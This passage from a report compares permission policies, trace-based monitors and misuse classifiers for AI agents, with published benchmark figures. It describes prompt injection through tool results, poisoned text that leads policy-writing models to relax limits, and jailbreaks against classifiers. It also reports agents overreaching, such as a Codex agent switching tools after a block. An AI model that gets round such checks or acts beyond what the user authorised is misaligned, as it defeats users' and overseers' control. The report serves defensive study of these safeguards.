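2. It sorts them by priority, putting "forbid" before "allow" when two rules tie.
3. It applies the first rule whose conditions match the arguments.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Because of the last step, Progent blocks whatever the policy's author didn't foresee, whereas an intrusion detection rule misses it. Gaps in a Progent policy therefore mostly interrupt legitimate work. Blocking by default also makes it safer to let an agent retry. When Sophos's software blocked the first download tool Codex tried, Codex switched to a second. Under Progent, the second tool would have needed its own rule allowing it.

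Progent assumes that the user is honest and that attackers can reach the agent only through tools and the data those tools return. It therefore defends against hijacking but not against a malicious user, who could ask for the permissions an attack needs. It also can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as text on a web page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one legitimate product over another.

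### Hand-written and model-written policies

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. AgentDojo (2024) has agents for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. Agent Security Bench, or ASB (2025), also gives the agent a malicious tool. The results below come from the first version of the paper, in which the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote any model-written policies.

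| Benchmark | Who wrote the policy | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | No policy | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| ASB | The model | 7.3% | 68.6% |
| ASB | A person | 0% | 69.4% |
| AgentDojo | No policy | 41.2% | 53.4% |
| AgentDojo | A person wrote general rules and the model wrote rules for each task | 2.2% | 61.2% |

On ASB, the hand-written policy stopped every attack, and agents completed at least as many tasks under it as under the model's policy. But the person who wrote it had a list of the tools that the developers trusted, and allowed only those. The model had no such list and had to infer which tools were legitimate from their names and descriptions. Most of its failures involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. With the list, a model could probably have written the same rule.

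On AgentDojo, a person wrote only a small part of the policy, mainly to allow tools that only read data, and the model decided what else each task required. When the model wrote its rules once, from the user's request alone, 3.8% of attacks succeeded. But without any attack, agents completed 70.1% of their tasks under these rules, compared with 79.4% with no policy.

Some of those tasks failed because nobody could have known at the start which calls they would need. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent is collecting employees' hobbies from Slack when it finds that someone has posted a link to a blog instead. Progent can therefore have the model revise its rules during the task. With revisions, the Slack agent's task completion rate when not under attack rose from 61.9% to 90.5%, and the overall rate rose to 76.3%.

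A revision can also tighten the rules. If a user asks an agent to pay Apple without giving an account number, the first policy may allow a payment to anyone. Once the agent has looked up the number, the model can limit payments to that account. On the banking tasks, revisions reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.7% to 2.8%.

To revise a policy, however, the model must read the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's text. When Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote the policies, allowing revisions raised the attack success rate in banking from 2.1% to 31.9%. GPT-4o was much harder to mislead. When attackers addressed instructions to the policy-writing model, the overall attack success rate rose from 2.2% to at most 4.0%, although one of these attacks reached 12.5% in banking.

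*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's policies remain error-prone when written by hand, despite its checking tools, and that when a model updates them, hostile tool results may cause it to relax the limits. The results for Llama support the second criticism. Current models are much stronger than those tested and may resist better, but an attacker's text can still reach the model that sets the limits.

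### Learning rules from normal work

A clinic's agent that sends patients to the right department does much the same thing every day, so its past work could show what to allow. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, derive rules from such records, as follows:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. The system doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
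2. An algorithm arranges the tools in levels. In the clinic, looking up symptoms comes first and recommending departments second. The departments themselves share a third level, because the agent can consult them in any order.
3. The system splits each record into short units, so a case that involves both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units.
4. A language model turns each unit into a rule, for instance that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. It then merges similar rules, so that one rule covers both knee pain and arm pain.
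5. When the agent handles a new case, the system checks whether each unit follows a known sequence. If so, a language model checks whether the contents fit the rule.

If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the sequence is familiar but the contents don't fit, so the system raises an alert at the last step.

Liu and colleagues built test data for this clinic agent and for an agent that handles a manufacturer's purchase requests. Each set has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong contents. The detection rates below are the published ones, and the false-positive rates follow from the published precision and accuracy:

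| Language model used | Agent | Abnormal runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic | 96% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing | 93% | about 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Clinic | 97% | about 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Purchasing | 93% | about 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Clinic | 93% | about 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Purchasing | 71% | about 22% |

Without the learned rules, DeepSeek-V3 detected only 78% of the clinic's abnormal runs. In purchasing, every run that TraceAegis missed had a familiar sequence, so the failures were all in the language model's check of the contents.

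About half of the runs behind these figures were abnormal, far more than in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the best result in the table would have a precision of about 3%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the system on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The system detected 132 of 140 disrupted sequences that the company's testers created. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for that test, so it doesn't show how often the system would have interrupted the company's ordinary work.

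The system learns what is normal from past records, so it can misjudge cases when the work changes. If the clinic opened a dental department, the first dental cases would follow an unfamiliar sequence and raise alerts until somebody added them to the records of normal work. If it closed its psychiatry department, the old sequence would still count as normal, because new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. Liu and colleagues tested the system only on fixed workflows, so their results don't show how quickly error rates would rise as the work changed. A clinic could relearn the rules from recent records only, but it might then lose the rules for rare, legitimate cases.

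### Cheap rules that choose what a model examines

A language model can assess an action in context, but using it to examine every action takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) first check actions with gate rules, which take little compute. A rule fires on a risky action, or on a risky combination such as reading sensitive data and later sending data out. The system then pauses the action while an auditing model reads the agent's recent history and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

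Another model, the optimiser, writes the gate rules and the auditor's prompt. It begins with one broad rule and a generic prompt. In each round it sees examples of harmful runs that the system missed and harmless runs that it flagged, and proposes new rules and a new prompt. The system keeps a revision only if it improves this score:

*J* = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / starting token cost)

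After five rounds, the system detected 95.0% of harmful runs in the tuning data with 7.5% false positives. It used 15,700 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run, down from 34,300. The score was therefore 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829, up from 0.325 at the start.

Zhang and colleagues, at Purdue University, tested the system in October 2026 on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of office tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both auditor and optimiser. The test had 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones, from tasks that the optimiser had not seen:

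| Method | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule and prompt | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules and prompt after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning reduced the cost by 69% compared with auditing everything, but missed about nine more harmful runs in every hundred. That trade could suit a company with thousands of mostly harmless agents, which would save a great deal and have fewer false positives to handle. A company whose agents control payments might prefer to pay for every audit.

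The detection rates are less reliable than they look because Zhang and colleagues counted a detection whenever the model's provider refused to process an audit request. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 depended entirely on a refusal. Without such detections, its rate would be at least 55.6%, and the rate for auditing everything would be at least 64.2%. Treating a refusal as an alert is sensible in practice, since refusals mostly occurred on harmful runs, but the detection rate could change whenever the provider adjusts its safeguards, even if the rules stay the same.

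Zhang and colleagues also kept only runs that two separate graders both called clearly safe or clearly harmful, so the test omits borderline cases, which are probably the hardest for any auditor. In two small simulations with several agents, the system caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than auditing everything. The harmless runs included no legitimate sensitive operations, so they were an easy test of false alarms.

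### What changes when a model writes the rules

Models can write a separate policy for each task faster than any person could, but this still slows the agent down. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, the agent's own work took 4.5 seconds per task on average. Writing a policy added 1.6 seconds and revising it added 7.2, which almost tripled the total time. Hand-written rules make more sense where one rule can serve thousands of tasks, as the email rule can.

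Generated rules are harder to review, probably because there are more of them. A model may write new rules for each task and revise them several times before the task ends. A Progent policy has the same format whether a person or a model writes it, and a program can check it for overlapping conditions. Generated rules can also be muddled. When Liu and colleagues left out the step that splits records into units, the model merged visits to three departments into one rule and lost the oncology visit. Someone who knew the clinic could spot that mistake by reading the rule.

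A prompt is harder to check by reading because small changes in wording can have unexpected effects. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the provider refused to audit one run until the researchers removed the word "silently" from the description of the agent's task.

Automated tuning can also overfit, meaning that the rules suit the examples used to write them better than they suit new cases. The auditor's detection rate fell from 95.0% on the tuning runs to 72.8% on the test, but that comparison exaggerates the problem, because the starting rules did worse on the test runs as well:

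| Runs | Detected before tuning | Detected after tuning | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning | 47.5% | 95.0% | 47.5 |
| Validation | 31.7% | 78.0% | 46.3 |
| Test | 37.0% | 72.8% | 35.8 |

The gain was about 12 points smaller on the test, where every task was new. It had barely shrunk in validation, probably because 32 of the 51 validation tasks also appeared in the tuning data. A company that checked its tuned rules only on familiar tasks would overestimate how well they work. The false-positive rate was less stable, at 7.5% in tuning, 24.2% in validation and 5.9% in the test, but these rates reflect only three, eight and four false positives.

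People can fit rules to a test too. In another of Progent's experiments, the goal of the attack was to make a medical-records agent delete its database. The researchers wrote a policy that forbade the deletion tool, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. This shows that the rule works, but not that someone who had never seen the attack would have written it.

When a task is ambiguous, a model has to guess what the user will need, and Progent's first policies were sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow. People tend to put off the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private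 data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" avoids a bad rule, but the person still has to decide each time the agent asks.

Poisoned text is more dangerous when a model writes the rules, as the results for Llama show. Progent limits the danger by having the model decide, before it sees a tool's result, whether to revise the rules, and by never letting a revision change the hand-written ones. Rules learned from records have a similar weakness, though Liu and colleagues did not test it. If an attack got into the records of normal work, the system could learn the attack's sequence as normal, and later data would not remove it. An attacker who could influence the optimiser's examples might also teach it to skip certain actions. An attacker can deceive a person who writes rules by hand too, but has to do so directly.

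### A model proposes a rule and a person approves it

A company can combine the two methods by letting a model draft the rules and a person accept or reject them. Claude Code, for example, has a command that scans past sessions for safe commands that caused repeated permission prompts, then suggests a list of permissions for the user to add to a settings file.

A 2026 revision of Progent applies the idea during a task. It checks whether a proposed update narrows the agent's permissions or expands them, since an expansion carries more risk. In this version, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and with manual approval it fell to 0%. Only about 6% of updates needed approval. (The starting figure differs from the earlier 41.2% at least partly because Shi and colleagues removed two attack tasks that they considered unrealistic.)

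But Shi and colleagues assumed that the approver in that test was a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject any update that added an attacker's address. The 0% result therefore shows what approval can achieve if the approver makes no such mistakes.

Real approvers are much less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Even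 so, the decline over a session suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive.

Yan's study had similar results. People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people asked to approve every action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. In the standing-rules group, the agent carried out 148 actions beyond what users had asked for, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether having rules made people less careful.

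Broad rules are another risk, because a rule approved by mistake allows every later call that matches it. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with a general-purpose program such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. Someone who writes such a rule would probably also approve one that a model wrote.

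Predicting what the user would decide can reduce the burden. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that learns from people's earlier choices about data access. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but its accuracy was only 66.9% for users with no history. The study also found that people still grant agents more access than they should, so a model that predicts their choices accurately may also grant too much.

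People may review a proposed rule more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Like plans, proposed rules come up less often than individual requests and affect more of the work. But neither Anthropic's testers nor Yan's participants reviewed rules proposed by a model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

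The company with the email rule could reasonably let the model narrow permissions by itself but require approval to widen them. If the rule kept blocking invoices to the accountant, the model could propose adding that one address. The approver should see which past emails the change would have allowed, and should check the address against the company's own records, because the request to add it may have come from a planted email.

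## Misuse classifiers and how their policies are updated

Permission rules check what an agent does with its tools. AI providers also use classifiers to enforce their decisions about which requests their models should answer. One way to build a misuse classifier is to turn a written policy into thousands of labelled examples and train a model on them. Another is to give the policy to a reasoning model, which reads it for every case. To change the policy, the provider has to retrain the first kind of classifier, but only has to edit the written policy for the second.

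### From written principles to a trained filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers follow the first design. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the original version to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method works as follows:

1. People write a "constitution", which lists what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry.
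2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and adds known kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards).
4. Engineers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies. The second scores a reply while the model is writing it and can stop it partway.
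5. The engineers choose the score at which the system blocks, aiming to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below a set limit.

Testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field, in the first prototype, and none of their reports contained one. But the prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

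Sharma and colleagues then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers on a constitution for chemical weapons. On an automated test, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

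### The 2026 version

The original system checked the user's message and the model's reply separately, so it missed some harmful exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that checks both together. This took more compute, so they added a first stage that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

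Cunningham and colleagues tested each step with human attackers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
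| Message and reply read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, which makes it practical to check everything.

The new design reduced refusals by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.050%. But when Cunningham and colleagues reran the original design with newly set thresholds, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a drop of about a third. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two before it.

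The evidence on jailbreaks is even more limited, because testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system is probably at least as hard to break as the original, but one jailbreak is too few to estimate how much harder it is.

### Two retrainings in the summer of 2026

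Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic gave both a wide "safety margin", so that they block many requests that are probably harmless but miss fewer harmful ones. Blocked requests go to a less capable model.

The cyber classifier was the first to change, after Amazon researchers reported a way past it and the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a retrained classifier on 30 June. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic's tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, so the retrained classifier produces some extra false positives to block something people could do with other models.

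The biology classifier, by contrast, became less restrictive. When Fable 5 launched, it blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about health. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from inside and outside experts. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (dual use means useful for both good and harmful purposes). In testing, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

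That figure doesn't show how much better the classifier had become at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. A provider can also cut false positives by making a classifier more lenient, and Anthropic gives no miss rate for the old or new version.

### A model that reads the policy each time

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download and run. Each model receives a policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from examples labelled under it, because it never receives the policy itself.

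OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best. The guide advises against words like "usually" and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. A developer can include several policies at once, but each addition lowers accuracy a little.

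OpenAI tested the models on its own data under several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. It also used two public collections of labelled text. Their results are F1 scores, which combine precision and the detection rate into one number:

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
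| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The first column understates how accurately the models judge individual policies. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test included, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy.

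These results can't be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI reports no false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and did not have people attack the models in their role as classifiers. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) cover the models only as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. OpenAI also warns in the report that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that don't match the policy. A reviewer should therefore treat the reasoning as a clue to the decision and check it against the policy text.

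OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, particularly for complex risks, and that they are faster and use less compute. Its own reasoning model, the Safety Reasoner, has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To reduce this computing load in fields such as biology, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and the Safety Reasoner judges only that.

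In March 2026, OpenAI was still building on the same model. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers developers ready-made policies to use with the model.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic uses the second design to supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier replaces many of the user's manual approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes the classifier as a Claude model that reads a written policy before each risky action. Anthropic writes most of the policy, including the rules for deciding whether a user authorised something. Users can edit the parts that set which systems to trust, what to block, and what to exempt.

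The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged:

| Test | Errors after the first stage | Errors after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
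| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but more than doubles the false negatives. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Wrong blocks are tolerable at this rate because the agent can usually try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision back to a person.

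The 17% miss rate is the most important figure and the least certain. It is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the policy but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

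The argument for accepting such errors is that people make more of them. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and that many stopped paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. The company still said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it made auto mode the default on several plans.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Better evidence comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

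Auto mode is also a rare case in which the effect of a classifier update was measured. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the user's code repository. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without the retest, nobody would have known about the newly missed attacks. Anthropic's August account gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened version.

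### One new tool under both designs

Suppose someone releases PortLantern, a hypothetical free program that finds the computers on a network and logs in to any that still have a default password. Companies use it to find their own weak spots, and attackers use it to break in. A provider has to decide what its model may do with PortLantern.

A rule about the program's name would not be enough. Anthropic set out four categories for Fable 5's cyber classifier in July 2026, and requests about PortLantern could fall into all of them:

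| Request | Likely category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule that detects PortLantern | Benign | Allow |
| List a company's publicly reachable computers | Low-risk dual use | Often allow, but block many to be safe |
| Log in to the computers with default passwords | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Hide PortLantern from antivirus software | Prohibited | Block |

For a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy writer could put the decision into words directly:

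```
INSTRUCTIONS  Answer 1 if the request breaks this policy,
              0 if it does not, or REVIEW if unclear.
DEFINITIONS   PortLantern: a program that finds computers and
              logs in to those with default passwords.
VIOLATES      Using it on systems without the owner's permission.
              Hiding it from security software.
SAFE          Detecting it, removing it, or fixing what it found.
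REVIEW        The user claims to have the owner's permission.
EXAMPLES      "Write an alert for PortLantern logins."      -> 0
              "Stop the antivirus from noticing it."        -> 1
              "Run it on my client's network."              -> REVIEW
```

With a trained classifier, the policy writer would add similar lines to the constitution. A model would then generate many examples of each kind, and engineers would retrain the classifier and choose its threshold again. The two changes compare as follows:

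| | Trained classifier | Model that reads the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who edits what | Policy staff edit the constitution, and engineers produce new data and a new classifier | Policy staff edit the text |
| What to retest | PortLantern requests, known jailbreaks and harmless traffic on every subject | PortLantern requests and the test cases for every other policy in the prompt |
| When it takes effect | After retraining, which took 18 days to several weeks in Anthropic's two cases | At the next request after the new text goes live |
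| How to undo it | Put the old classifier back | Put the old text back |

Both designs need broad retesting after a policy update. A classifier retrained on PortLantern examples might start to block ordinary questions about passwords. Editing the policy text doesn't change the model, but adding rules can make the model less accurate on the old ones. OpenAI recommends running a revised policy on sample content before using it, to find definitions that are too broad.

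A policy writer can undo a text edit by deleting the one line that caused trouble. This is easier and more precise than going back to an old classifier, which also discards anything else the retraining improved. In either case, somebody still has to find the people the faulty version blocked or the harmful requests it let through.

A company using auto mode could make its own change to the policy. For example, a penetration-testing firm could exempt PortLantern on its test network while it remained blocked for everyone else's agents. This would suit the firm, but the provider would no longer control the whole policy, and a careless exemption would take effect as quickly as a careful one.

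### Verified access for dual-use work

The request "Run it on my client's network" is hard to classify under either design, because a hired tester and a thief could type the same words. Better policy wording or more training data won't reveal which of them is asking. The provider needs information from outside the conversation, and verified-user programmes are one way to get it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026:

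| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, and the US government helps with the review |

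Higher access levels require more evidence. An individual applying for the first level shows government identification, while a testing firm applying for the second must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden to everyone. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, and approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

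OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar programme. Verified defenders get fewer refusals from the classifiers. A smaller group gets GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, with little change in its abilities.

Verification shows who a user is and what they usually do, but not whether they currently have permission to test a particular network. Anthropic therefore has in-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though a classifier can't check this from the conversation. Anyone who stole a verified account would also get its weaker safeguards, so both companies require stronger login protection, and Anthropic also limits how long access keys last.

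These programmes also exclude some legitimate testers. Independent penetration testers can't get Red Team Access as individuals, and a new firm without an accreditation or similar proof has to wait until its business registration is a year old. In July, Anthropic said it expected to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to known good users. Legitimate testers who can't qualify still face that kind of block.

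### Whether automation keeps a policy current

Automation shortens some steps. A model can write thousands of training examples about PortLantern much faster than people can, and a reasoning model can apply a new policy sentence to every request that follows. OpenAI says it often launches a model with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. Relaxing them would be slower if each change required retraining.

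A classifier can enforce a policy quickly even when the policy is out of date. Fable 5's classifier enforced the broad biology block until people rewrote the constitution. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the several weeks this took went to writing, consultation and retraining, so it is unclear how much time a faster method would have saved. People also initiated the change that followed Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, when they looked at the results and chose which behaviour the classifiers should target.

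People also supply the answers that the automated parts learn from. OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. In Anthropic's method, a model writes the examples for categories that people defined. If the constitution is unclear about whether a client's verbal permission is enough, the model may write examples on both sides or pick one without flagging the choice. A disputed case can then enter the training data labeled as if it were settled, even though no person decided it.

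Human review also causes delays. In the autumn of 2026, high demand pushed Anthropic's decisions on Red Team Access past the two-week target. If PortLantern became popular overnight, a provider could block it the same day, while professional testers might wait weeks for permission to use it.

Some policy choices, such as whether to tell users about a safeguard, do not show up as classification errors. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on the development of advanced AI models. After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".
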